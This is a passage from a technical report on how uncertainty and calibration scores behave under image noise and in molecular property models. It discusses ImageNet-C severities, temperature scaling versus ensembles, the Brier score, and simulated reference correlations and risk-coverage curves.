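*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) gives the same five values for ImageNet. The heaviest noise for CIFAR is therefore weaker than severity 2 for ImageNet, and the last three CIFAR levels differ by only 0.02. A curve that flattens between severities 3 and 5 on CIFAR may just reflect this spacing. The code clips the noisy pixels, so heavier noise also reduces contrast.

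*SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5, the top of the ImageNet scale, because the corruption often hides the object, which makes the label doubtful. A good uncertainty score should be high for every image in which nobody could recognise the object, so ranking such images by score means little. In *SwordBench*'s tests of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from severity 3 upwards.

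### The 2019 comparison

Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only accuracy and the stability of predictions. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, turned the corruptions into a test of uncertainty. They used 16 types at five intensities, or 80 corrupted test sets each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and compared these methods:

- the top softmax probability of an ordinary network
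- the same probability after temperature scaling, a correction fitted on clean validation images
- Monte Carlo dropout, in the whole network or only in its last layer
- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, again in the whole network or only in its last layer

The networks were ResNets, a common type of image classifier, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. Whole-network variational inference is missing from the ImageNet results because it was hard to get working at that size.

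Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption increased, whichever method Ovadia and colleagues used. Their appendix gives quartiles over all the corrupted test sets, with no separate rows for Gaussian noise. These are the quartiles of expected calibration error for the main methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | ImageNet: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
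|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling did well where calibration was easy. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly better than the ensemble at the 25th percentile, but at the 75th its calibration error was 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. It was still better than no correction at every quartile in the table. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a third data set, of clicks on advertisements, which they corrupted by replacing categories at random. There, temperature scaling did worse than no correction, with a median calibration error of 0.113 compared with 0.097.

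Ensembles performed best under corruption on both image sets. A group of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one, so Ovadia and colleagues checked whether size alone explained the result. They doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, and neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. They also varied the number of networks in the ensemble under increasing Gaussian blur. Results kept improving up to 50 networks, but five gave most of the gain.

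Like an across-level correlation, calibration error at each severity does not measure how well a score ranks predictions of the same severity.

### The Brier score

Ovadia and colleagues also report the Brier score, which combines calibration with how informative the probabilities are. For one image it is

Σ (p_c − y_c)²

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The Brier score of a test set is the average over its images. Zero is perfect. Giving each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 scores 0.9, and doing the same with 1,000 classes scores 0.999.

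The average can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

The split is easiest to see for a yes-or-no event, in this case that a prediction is right. Only the squared difference for "right" is counted, and the predictions are grouped by confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high if the groups differ in how often they are right. Uncertainty here is a property of the data, equal to a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

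Suppose two classifiers are both right 80% of the time. Classifier A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8. Classifier B gives half of its predictions a confidence of 1.0 and is right on 95% of them. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 65% of them.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0225 |
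| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.15 |

B is worse calibrated but has the better Brier score, because its confidence separates safer predictions from riskier ones.

When the Brier score is computed over all class probabilities, its uncertainty term depends only on how common each class is. Corrupting the images doesn't change how common the classes are, so any resulting rise in the score comes from worse reliability, worse resolution or both.

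On ImageNet, dropout had a much lower median calibration error than the ordinary network (0.043 against 0.102) but a slightly higher median Brier score (0.754 against 0.733). Its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies but less informative about which class was right. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling. This is true of calibration error at every quartile in the table, but temperature scaling had a lower median Brier score on ImageNet (0.726). The ensemble was best on both measures, with a median Brier score of 0.667.

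Heavy corruption left little information for any method to use. At the 75th percentile, the ordinary network's Brier score on ImageNet was 0.914, not far below the 0.999 it would get by giving every class the same probability.

### Why a correction fitted on clean images stops working

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced to neural networks, divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Values of T above 1 lower the confidence, and values below 1 raise it. The engineer chooses the T that gives the true labels of held-out images the highest likelihood.

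A single constant can correct only the typical gap between confidence and accuracy in the images used to fit it. Noise changes this gap, because accuracy usually falls faster than confidence. With two classes, dividing the logits by T divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T. The table below shows two invented models, one overconfident on clean images and the other underconfident. Each row follows predictions with the same raw confidence.

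| | Overconfident model | Underconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Fitted T | 1.48 | 0.63 |
| Corrected confidence | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy under noise | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gap under noise, uncorrected | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Gap under noise, corrected | 0.28 | 0.12 |

For the overconfident model, the correction is in the right direction but much too small, since T would have to be 7.3 under noise. This resembles the image results of Ovadia and colleagues, where temperature scaling got worse with corruption but still beat the uncorrected network. For the underconfident model, the correction raises confidence just as accuracy falls, so leaving the model uncorrected would have been better.

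Ensembles avoid part of this problem because their correction depends on the input. Suppose five networks must choose between a cat and a dog, and each gives its choice a probability of 0.9. If all five choose the cat, the average probability for the cat is 0.9. If noise makes two of them switch to the dog, that average drops to 0.58, although each network is as confident as before. The correction works only if the networks make different mistakes. If the noise pushes all of them towards the same wrong class, the ensemble is just as overconfident as its members.

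Temperature scaling also does little for ranking. With two classes it cannot change the order of the confidence scores, and with more classes it usually changes it only slightly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but brought the classifiers no closer to an ideal ordering of their predictions. Deep ensembles did improve the ordering.

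### Does the 2019 ordering still hold?

The networks that Ovadia and colleagues tested are now old, and the direction of the calibration error has changed since. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet-C. The calibration error of the three older designs rose with corruption severity, as expected. The three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident on clean images, and their calibration error fell as the corruption got worse.

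Calibration error can fall because two faults cancel out. Suppose a model is underconfident, with an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77%. If noise lowers both to 71%, the overall gap disappears, even though confidence fell by only 6 points while accuracy fell by 15. With more noise, the model becomes overconfident.

Temperature scaling had the effects that the underconfident example predicts. On clean images, it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. The corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried also helped the newer models at severities 1 and 2, but the benefit shrank as corruption increased. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the error by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with corruption for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.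 They therefore attribute the unusual pattern on ImageNet to how the models were trained, especially on huge numbers of similar images, rather than to their architecture.

Other recent work also found temperature scaling unreliable under corruption, though the details vary by model. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling often did better than no correction but deteriorated badly at high severity, especially under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) found that temperature scaling frequently made the calibration of transformers worse, for example under shot noise, snow and JPEG compression. Both papers propose a replacement for temperature scaling and so benefit from showing that it fails, but their findings agree with those of Hekler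 and colleagues.

The position of ensembles is more mixed. Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, compared deep ensembles of four networks with cheaper versions in which the members share most of their weights. In LoRA-Ensemble, each member adds small trainable matrices to a shared, frozen network. In σN-Ens, their own method, the members differ mainly in how strongly they weight the shared network's features. The table gives the expected calibration error of ViT-B/16, a widely used image transformer, averaged over 15 corruption types:

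| Method | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | Severity 5 | CIFAR-100-C, severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.042 | 0.096 | 0.082 | 0.236 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.171 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 0.067 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| σN-Ens | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.127 |

The deep ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than the single network at every severity on both data sets, so that part of the 2019 ordering still holds. But it was no longer always the best method. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, LoRA-Ensemble had a fifth of the deep ensemble's calibration error, but its accuracy was 3.5 points lower. In another test, with convolutional networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble's calibration error rose from 0.056 to 0.167 between severities 1 and 5, while that of σN-Ens rose only from 0.054 to 0.065. σN-Ens was also more accurate.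 With a ResNet-50, both methods had calibration errors above 0.2 at severity 5.

There are two reasons for caution about the transformer results. First, all members of the deep ensemble started from the same pretrained network, so they are less independent than the ten networks of Ovadia and colleagues, and their mistakes are probably more alike. Second, LoRA-Ensemble's calibration on clean ImageNet images varied widely between training runs, with a mean error of 0.061 and a standard deviation of 0.092 over three runs.

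Suteu and Şerban did not test temperature scaling, and Hekler and colleagues did not test deep ensembles, so neither study repeats the whole 2019 comparison. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, but on natural changes such as a new hospital scanner instead of graded noise. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models whichever correction they used. The two methods also worked well together. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging gave better calibration on the changed data, while applying it to the finished ensemble was usually better on familiar data. A good explanation is that disagreements between already calibrated members make the ensemble somewhat underconfident on familiar images, so it is less likely to be overconfident when accuracy falls on unfamiliar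 ones. Fitting T after averaging removes this underconfidence.

I think ensembling is still the safer choice under noise, but the evidence no longer supports always ranking deep ensembles first.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. One confidence score is the number it writes when the user asks how sure it is. The other is the average probability it assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Users cannot see these probabilities for many commercial models.

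Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two scores for small open models on 100 photographs of food with four possible answers each. In the most damaging test, Ferdous darkened the images and added Gaussian noise. The results for one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, were:

| Images | Accuracy | Failure AUROC, written confidence | Failure AUROC, word probability |
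|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Low light, severity 1 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Low light, severity 2 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low light, severity 3 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Ferdous concludes that word probability detects errors well until the damage becomes severe. The evidence that it works well at lower severities is weak. On clean images, an accuracy of 0.99 on 100 images means one wrong answer, so the 0.92 shows only that this answer had a lower probability than most of the others. Even at severity 2 there were only eight wrong answers.

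The failure at severity 3 is much clearer. Accuracy fell by 0.77, to below chance, while the average written confidence fell by only 0.03 and the average word probability by 0.06. A rejection threshold set on clean images would probably have let most of the wrong answers through. The test combined darkness with noise, so its results don't show how much of this was due to the noise.

Ferdous also applied temperature scaling to one of the confidence scores, with T = 0.5 fitted on clean images. The calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean images but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 at severity 3. Ferdous explains that rescaling a nearly constant score cannot add information. This is true, but the error rose because the correction raised confidence. A T of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, which turns a confidence of 0.87 into 0.98. With an accuracy of 0.22, the gap between confidence and accuracy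 becomes 0.76.

Ferdous reports that Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025) tested three large commercial models, since superseded, on five severities of Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression. The researchers had access only to the confidence the models stated in writing. Calibration error rose with severity, and the models remained overconfident throughout.

Newer models' uncertainty scores respond to noise, but not dependably. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), adding Gaussian noise to an image raised uncertainty between 61% and 80% of the time across the four main models. A score that changed at random would rise at most half the time.

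### What random noise leaves untested

Gaussian noise affects every part of an image about equally, whereas a person standing in front of the object hides the evidence in one place and leaves the rest of the image sharp. When *VLM-UQBench* removed the relevant evidence from the image, uncertainty rose in only 57% to 64% of cases, less often than under Gaussian noise for all four models. A model that passes a noise test may therefore still be overconfident when the image lacks the evidence needed to answer.

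The best method can change too. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated or shifted images of handwritten digits, variational inference did better than ensembles under strong shifts, even though it was the least accurate method on clean images. In the advertising data, dropout overtook ensembles on the Brier score once more than 60% of the categories were random. Those tests changed the data set as well as the corruption, so they do not isolate the effect of either. They still justify reporting each corruption type separately, because an average over 15 types can hide the fact that a method does well on blur and badly on noise.

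One way to compare corruption types is to express each as an equivalent level of Gaussian noise. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* added Gaussian noise at 40 levels and found the level that changed its measure of image quality as much as a given corruption did. This matches corruptions by how much they degrade the picture, which may differ from how much they mislead a classifier.

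Tests with random noise also give little information about the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average performance over common corruptions from performance under a small change chosen to harm a particular classifier most. The difference is very large for images because they have so many pixels. If a classifier's output is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights w, independent noise with standard deviation σ changes the output by about σ‖w‖, because most of the individual changes cancel. A change of the same overall size but proportional to the weights moves the output by σ√d‖w‖. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values, so the chosen change has 388 times the effect. To match the effect of severity 1 noise, it would need a typical change of 0.0002 per value, about a twentieth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

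Real networks have the same weakness as weighted sums, and it extends to their confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that deliberately chosen perturbations can make a classifier's confidence scores unreliable without changing its accuracy.

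## Molecular properties and the correlation a correct score would earn

A model that predicts a chemical property is nearly always off by some amount, whereas an image classifier is either right or wrong. Chemists often judge the uncertainty scores of property models by their Spearman correlation with the size of the error, and they disagree about how high a good correlation is.

In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) collected three examples of correlations between uncertainty scores and errors. Tynes et al. found correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 on various tasks and called their score "a useful proxy for error across all tasks examined". Greenman et al. found 0.52 and warned against relying on the order of the scores to predict the order of the errors. In *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Hirschfeld, Swanson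 and colleagues (2020) found values from −0.17 to 0.34 on one data set and concluded that no method did particularly well there. Whether a correlation of 0.5 is good depends on the correlation a correct score would have had on the same predictions, which is usually far below 1.

### Why a correct score does not reach 1

Suppose that a model's predicted standard deviation σ is exactly right for every molecule. Each error is then

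error = σz

where z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score contains σ but not z, and z is often small: 38% of draws lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A prediction with a large σ therefore often turns out to be accurate, while one with a small σ rarely has a large error. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, gives this asymmetry as the reason not to expect a strong correlation.

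For two predictions with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the probability that the second has the larger error is

(2/π) arctan(σ₂/σ₁).

The probability that the error with standard deviation σ₂ is the larger of the two is 50% if σ₂ equals σ₁, 70% if it is twice σ₁, 80% if it is three times σ₁ and 94% if it is ten times σ₁. Even when one standard deviation is double the other, a correct score therefore ranks the two errors in the wrong order 30% of the time.

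The same probability gives the average Spearman correlation for a large test set:

ρ = 12 × average of [F(σ) × (2/π) arctan(σ/σ′)] − 3

where σ and σ′ belong to two randomly chosen predictions, and F(σ) is the share of predictions with a standard deviation below σ. If the standard deviations are spread evenly between a smallest and a largest value, the results are:

| Largest σ divided by smallest | Correlation of a correct score |
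|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
| Smallest is zero | 0.61 |

Rasmussen and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation that drew one random error for each standard deviation. The correlation was 0.55 when the standard deviations were spread evenly from near zero, and 0.31 when they ran only from 0.5 to 1.5. They consider the narrower range more realistic for chemistry, where the highest uncertainties are roughly three times the lowest. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore be close to the maximum possible on one test set and unattainable on another.

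Much higher correlations require standard deviations that differ by orders of magnitude. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 for models that predict the forces on atoms, with uncertainty scores spanning nearly five orders of magnitude. A second score in the same comparison also reached 0.87, even though predictions with the same score had errors that differed by up to a factor of 100.

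Noise in the labels lowers the attainable correlation because it adds the same amount of variance to every error. Hirschfeld and colleagues found a large difference in correlation between two data sets on how compounds divide between octanol (an oily alcohol) and water. For one network with a variance output, the correlation averaged about 0.65 on the data set whose labels come from a formula and about 0.1 on the one whose labels are laboratory measurements. They note that the measurement error can be around 0.5 log units and that the measured values cover a narrow range.

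Label noise lowers the correlation that a correct score can reach. If a model's own errors have standard deviations spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, a correct score has a correlation of 0.51 with error size. Adding independent label noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes the total standard deviations range from 0.51 to 1.12 and lowers the correlation to about 0.25. Label noise does not fully explain the result on measured labels, though. The quarter of predictions with the lowest scores had a higher root-mean-square error than the full test set, which a correct score would produce only by chance.

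### Simulating the reference

Real standard deviations are seldom evenly spread, so Rasmussen and colleagues compute a separate reference for every set of predictions:

1. Take the predicted standard deviation of each test prediction.
2. Draw a random error for each one from a normal distribution with mean zero and that standard deviation.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted standard deviations and the sizes of the simulated errors.
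4. Repeat the last two steps 1,000 times, and take the mean and standard deviation of the results.
5. Compare the mean with the correlation for the real errors.

The first test used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the trees' predictions. Nine forests, trained on 100 to 150,000 molecules, predicted a computed octanol-water value for 5,000 test molecules. The observed correlations were 0.10 to 0.14, and the simulated ones were 0.18 to 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

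The scores therefore fell clearly short of the reference, but by less than 0.1, whereas a comparison with 1 would have put the gap at 0.9. They were still useful, since in the forest with the most training data, the error among the most uncertain molecules was close to twice that among the least uncertain.

The second data set contains ionization potentials (the energy needed to remove an electron) of metal compounds. Rasmussen and colleagues compared two kinds of score. The first comes from an evidential network, which outputs the parameters of a distribution over the mean and variance of its prediction. The second, latent distance, is how far a molecule lies from its nearest training examples in a network's internal representation, and a fitted formula converts this distance into a standard deviation.

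| Score | Observed correlation | Simulated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.41 | 0.56 ± 0.05 |
| Latent distance | 0.22 | 0.27 ± 0.06 |

The evidential score has the higher correlation but misses its reference by three standard deviations, while the latent-distance score is within one standard deviation of its own reference. Because the two networks had similar overall errors, the evidential score is still the better choice for ranking predictions and keeping only the most reliable, as Rasmussen and colleagues also suggest. Latent distance is the better choice when the predicted standard deviations have to be believable.

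The two comparisons can disagree because the reference depends on the predicted standard deviations, which may be wrong. The clearest example is a network trained on 150,000 molecules. Its latent-distance score had an observed correlation of 0.23 but a simulated reference of only 0.13, because the formula produced standard deviations in too narrow a range. Rasmussen and colleagues then used a more flexible formula, which kept the molecules in the same order. The observed correlation therefore stayed at 0.23, while the reference rose to 0.24.

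Agreement with the reference therefore means that the errors are about as well sorted as the predicted standard deviations imply, but the ranking can still be poor. A model that gives nearly the same standard deviation to every molecule has a reference close to zero, which is easy to match.

### Comparing predicted and observed errors in bins

Rasmussen and colleagues got the most information from error-based calibration, a method that Levi et al. had proposed. It sorts the predictions by predicted standard deviation and divides them into bins. For each bin it compares two numbers:

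observed error = √(average of error²)

predicted error = √(average of σ²)

If the standard deviations are correct, plotting the first against the second gives a straight line with slope 1 and intercept 0.

For the nine random forests, the fitted lines had slopes between 0.55 and 0.69, and their intercepts fell from 0.62 to 0.23 as the training set grew. The line for the largest forest was 0.69σ + 0.23, so a predicted standard deviation of 0.5 corresponded to an observed error of about 0.58, and a prediction of 1 to an error of 0.92. Low predicted uncertainties were too low and high ones were too high, so the predictions were more spread out than the true values. This explains why the simulated correlations were higher than the observed ones.

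A measure of average calibration did not detect this fault. Its value was almost perfect for seven of the nine forests because the errors at the two ends cancelled out. The two scores again differed in a similar way on the ionization data, where the slope was 0.27 for the evidential score and 0.85 for latent distance.

The fitted line can also be used to correct σ. Replacing each σ with slope × σ + intercept, using a line fitted on validation data, brings the σ values closer in size to the observed errors. If the slope is positive, their order does not change, so neither does the Spearman correlation.

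The slope and intercept alone do not show whether a score tracks error. One latent-distance score, from a network trained on 10,000 molecules, had a slope of 1.12 and an intercept of −0.05, both close to ideal. But the fitted line explained only 31% of the variance in the points, and the correlation between score and error was −0.04.

The results also depend on bin size. With 250 normally distributed errors in a bin, as in these tests, the observed error has a sampling error of about 4.5%, compared with about 14% for 25. Smaller bins can reveal faults that larger ones average away, but they produce more false alarms.

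*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) summarizes the comparison as the average relative gap over 15 bins and reports it alongside the Spearman correlation, so the reader can judge scale and order separately.

### A reference for the risk-coverage curve

The oracle on a risk-coverage plot has the same problem as a target correlation of 1, because it sorts predictions by their actual errors, including the part that is pure chance. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, replaces it with a probabilistic reference built from the same kind of simulated errors. He computes a risk-coverage curve for each of several hundred sets of simulated errors (500 in his examples), then plots the mean curve and a band that contains 95% of the simulated curves.

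He recommends root-mean-square error as the measure of risk, because the mean reference curve then barely depends on the shape of the distribution that the simulated errors come from. Whatever the shape, the expected squared error of a prediction is σ², so the reference at any coverage is essentially

√(average of σ² among the predictions kept).

The five predictions from the start of this report had errors of 2, 5, 4, 12 and 9, listed in order of increasing score. Suppose their predicted standard deviations are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

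| Coverage | Observed risk | Oracle | Probabilistic reference | Reference if every σ is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 80% | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 100% | 7.3 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |

The probabilistic reference also tests calibration, because doubling every standard deviation doubles the reference but leaves the observed curve and the oracle unchanged, making the mismatch obvious. A curve that matches the oracle has perfect ranking, whatever the scale of its scores. A curve inside the probabilistic band has errors of about the predicted size at every coverage. If the curve is wholly below the band, the standard deviations are too large, and if it is above, they are too small.

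In his other 2022 paper, Pernot compares two uncertainty models for chemical reaction rates. Both rank the predictions identically, so their risk-coverage curves are the same. But one model's intervals were up to eight times too wide, while the other's were at most about two times too wide, and only the probabilistic references showed which model was better.

To measure the overall mismatch, Pernot adds up the gaps between the curve and its reference at 100 coverage levels. The limit for this total is the value that 95% of simulated data sets stay below. A random forest predicting the diffusion of impurities had a total of 9.5, against a limit of 1.1. A published recalibration method reduced the total to 1.5, still above its limit of 0.91. Dividing the original standard deviations by √2 instead gave 0.77, below its limit of 0.83. The division worked because the original standard deviations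 were too large by nearly the same factor throughout. It would not have worked on the other data sets he examined.

The curve works better than bins when a fault affects only a few predictions. In a data set on perovskites, a family of crystals, the curve dropped suddenly to zero among the most certain predictions. Pernot traced this to a group of errors smaller than 10⁻⁸, with predicted standard deviations around 0.01. The fault had not shown up in an analysis with 20 bins, which averaged these errors with their neighbours.

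### What the simulations assume

Both references require choosing a distribution for the simulated errors, usually the normal. Real errors often have heavier tails, meaning more very small and very large errors for the same standard deviation. The size of each error then depends more on chance, which lowers the correlation a correct score can reach. With standard deviations spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, that correlation is 0.31 for normal errors but 0.25 for errors from the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution.

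*Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) examines nine chemical data sets, two of them from Rasmussen and colleagues. In seven or eight of the nine, the errors divided by their predicted standard deviations were clearly not normally distributed. Pernot concludes that a simulated correlation is unreliable unless the error distribution is known, and that one can only check whether an observed correlation is positive. He also objects to comparing correlations between data sets, since a larger correlation is not necessarily better.

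That conclusion seems too strict for small correlations. In his own tests, low references were less sensitive to the error distribution. For the random forests, a Laplace distribution would reduce the references from about 0.19 to roughly 0.15, still above the observed values. In all nine of his data sets, the normal distribution and a heavier-tailed alternative gave the same answer on whether the correlation matched its reference, though he attributes this to chance. He suggests a sensible compromise, which is to repeat the simulation with a second distribution and discard the reference if the two results differ by more than their statistical uncertainty.

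The risk-coverage reference is safer if the risk is the root-mean-square error, which for a given σ does not depend on the shape of the error distribution. The mean absolute error does. For σ = 1, it is 0.80 with normal errors and 0.71 with Laplace errors. Even with the root-mean-square error, the width of the band depends on the shape, so a curve near the edge of the band is still hard to judge. Pernot now prefers to put the uncertainty on the observed curve by bootstrapping the test data.

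A different problem is that small ensembles can inflate the reference correlation. Suppose every input is equally difficult, so that no score can rank the errors, and a five-member ensemble estimates σ from five independent normal draws. Its estimates will still vary by about a third through chance. A simulation based on them would give a reference correlation of nearly 0.4, although the attainable correlation is zero. Pernot advises against any plot that sorts predictions by such noisy estimates.

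The simulation must also match how the tester measures error. In the motion-capture study by Pace and colleagues, each error was an average over 43 landmarks. Averaging cancels some of the chance variation, so a correct score could have a higher correlation with error there than the values in the first table. The size of the increase depends on how strongly the landmark errors in one frame are correlated. Successive frames also have similar errors, so a band based on independent draws would be too narrow.

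### How recent studies read their correlations

Simulated references have not become routine. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) still describes a correlation of 1 as perfect agreement and does not mention that a correct score would fall short of it. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) found a correlation of 0.229 for an ensemble of four models on 3.76 million molecules and called it a weak signal. That would be the highest correlation a correct score could reach if the true standard deviations differed by only a factor of two. They probably vary much more in such a large collection, in which case the signal is weak, but the correlation alone is not enough to show this.

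*Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) compares risk-coverage curves with an "ideal" curve and describes it as surprising that a poorly calibrated random forest has the steepest one. A steep curve is compatible with poor calibration, because a risk-coverage curve without a probabilistic reference contains no information about calibration.

In the newest case, *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier language models between 30 and 1,000 example molecules in the prompt, then asked each to predict a property of a new molecule and state a standard deviation. On three data sets that the models had not memorised, the correlations between stated uncertainty and error were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, with a maximum of 0.46. Busch and colleagues call this weak, although conventional chemistry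 models did about as well on the same molecules.

Judging by the first table, a correlation of 0.46 could be close to the limit. The models output explicit standard deviations, so a simulated reference would be easy to compute. But comparing the results with it would reveal only large differences, because each test set had 150 molecules, which leaves the correlations uncertain by about ±0.15.

On a fourth data set, which most of the models had memorised, the correlations rose to between about 0.4 and 0.6. Recalled values have almost no error, so the errors on that data set vary far more than usual and are easier to rank. The stated standard deviations were still the wrong size. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the root-mean-square error was 0.42 times the stated standard deviation on molecules that at least one model had recalled, and 1.27 times on the rest.

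### Noise sweeps raise the attainable correlation

A wider range of true standard deviations raises the correlation that a correct score can reach. Rasmussen and colleagues demonstrate this with an evidential network that learned the curve y = x³ from noisy points between −4 and 4. On test points from the same range, the observed correlation was 0.05 and the simulated one was 0.27. When they tested the same network on points between −6 and 6, a third of which lay outside the training range, both correlations rose to 0.65.

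Combining noise levels in a sweep has a similar effect. Suppose that the true standard deviations are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 at a low noise level, and that a higher noise level triples them all. Within either level, a correct score has a correlation of 0.31 with the errors. Pooling equal numbers of inputs from the two levels raises this to 0.55, although the score is no better at ranking inputs within a level. A score based only on the noise level would reach 0.49. A pooled correlation therefore needs a reference calculated from the pooled data, and should be reported with the correlation and reference for each level.

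Comparing the correlation with its simulated reference can also miss a score that fails to respond to noise. Suppose the predicted standard deviations are correct at the low noise level but stay between 0.5 and 1.5 at the high noise level. The pooled correlation is then 0.26 and its simulated reference is 0.31, a gap that a test with a few hundred inputs could easily miss. The risk-coverage curve shows the fault clearly, because the root-mean-square error at full coverage is 2.33 while its probabilistic reference is 1.04.

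An even simpler check is whether the average of (error/σ)² is 1 at each noise level. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, recommends this kind of test for any relevant property of the input. He calls it a test of adaptivity, whereas a test of consistency compares errors with σ across the range of σ. In the example, the average is 1 at the low noise level and 9 at the high one, so the standard deviations at the high level are too small by a factor of three.

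## Stereo depth, where the measures disagree as noise rises

A stereo camera takes two pictures side by side, and software estimates depth from how far each point shifts between them. This horizontal shift, called the disparity, is measured in pixels and is larger for nearer objects. Xiong and colleagues, who advised against Spearman correlation, tested a stereo network at increasing noise levels and recorded four uncertainty measures at each one. By the highest level, the average error had grown more than fivefold. Two of the measures improved, one got worse, and the fourth, Spearman correlation, stayed near zero throughout.

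In *Hinge-Wasserstein*, Xiong, Jonnarth and colleagues (2023) describe how they trained such a network. The network divides the range from 0 to 192 pixels into 96 bins and gives each bin a probability, so it can represent two separate guesses for a pixel on the edge of an object. The uncertainty score is probably the entropy of these probabilities, because the sweep's result on clean images matches the paper's entropy-based result.

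The test images come from Scene Flow, which has about 4,000 test pairs. They are computer-generated, so every pixel has an exact true disparity, although Xiong and colleagues call them real images. Xiong and colleagues added noise to both images in each pair after normalisation. If their noise levels are standard deviations, the highest, 0.5, is about 0.11 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, slightly less than severity 2 in ImageNet-C. If the levels are variances, the highest corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 on the same scale.

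### The three other measures

The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) summarizes the gap between a score's risk-coverage curve and the oracle's:

AUSE = average over α of [R_score(α) − R_oracle(α)] / R

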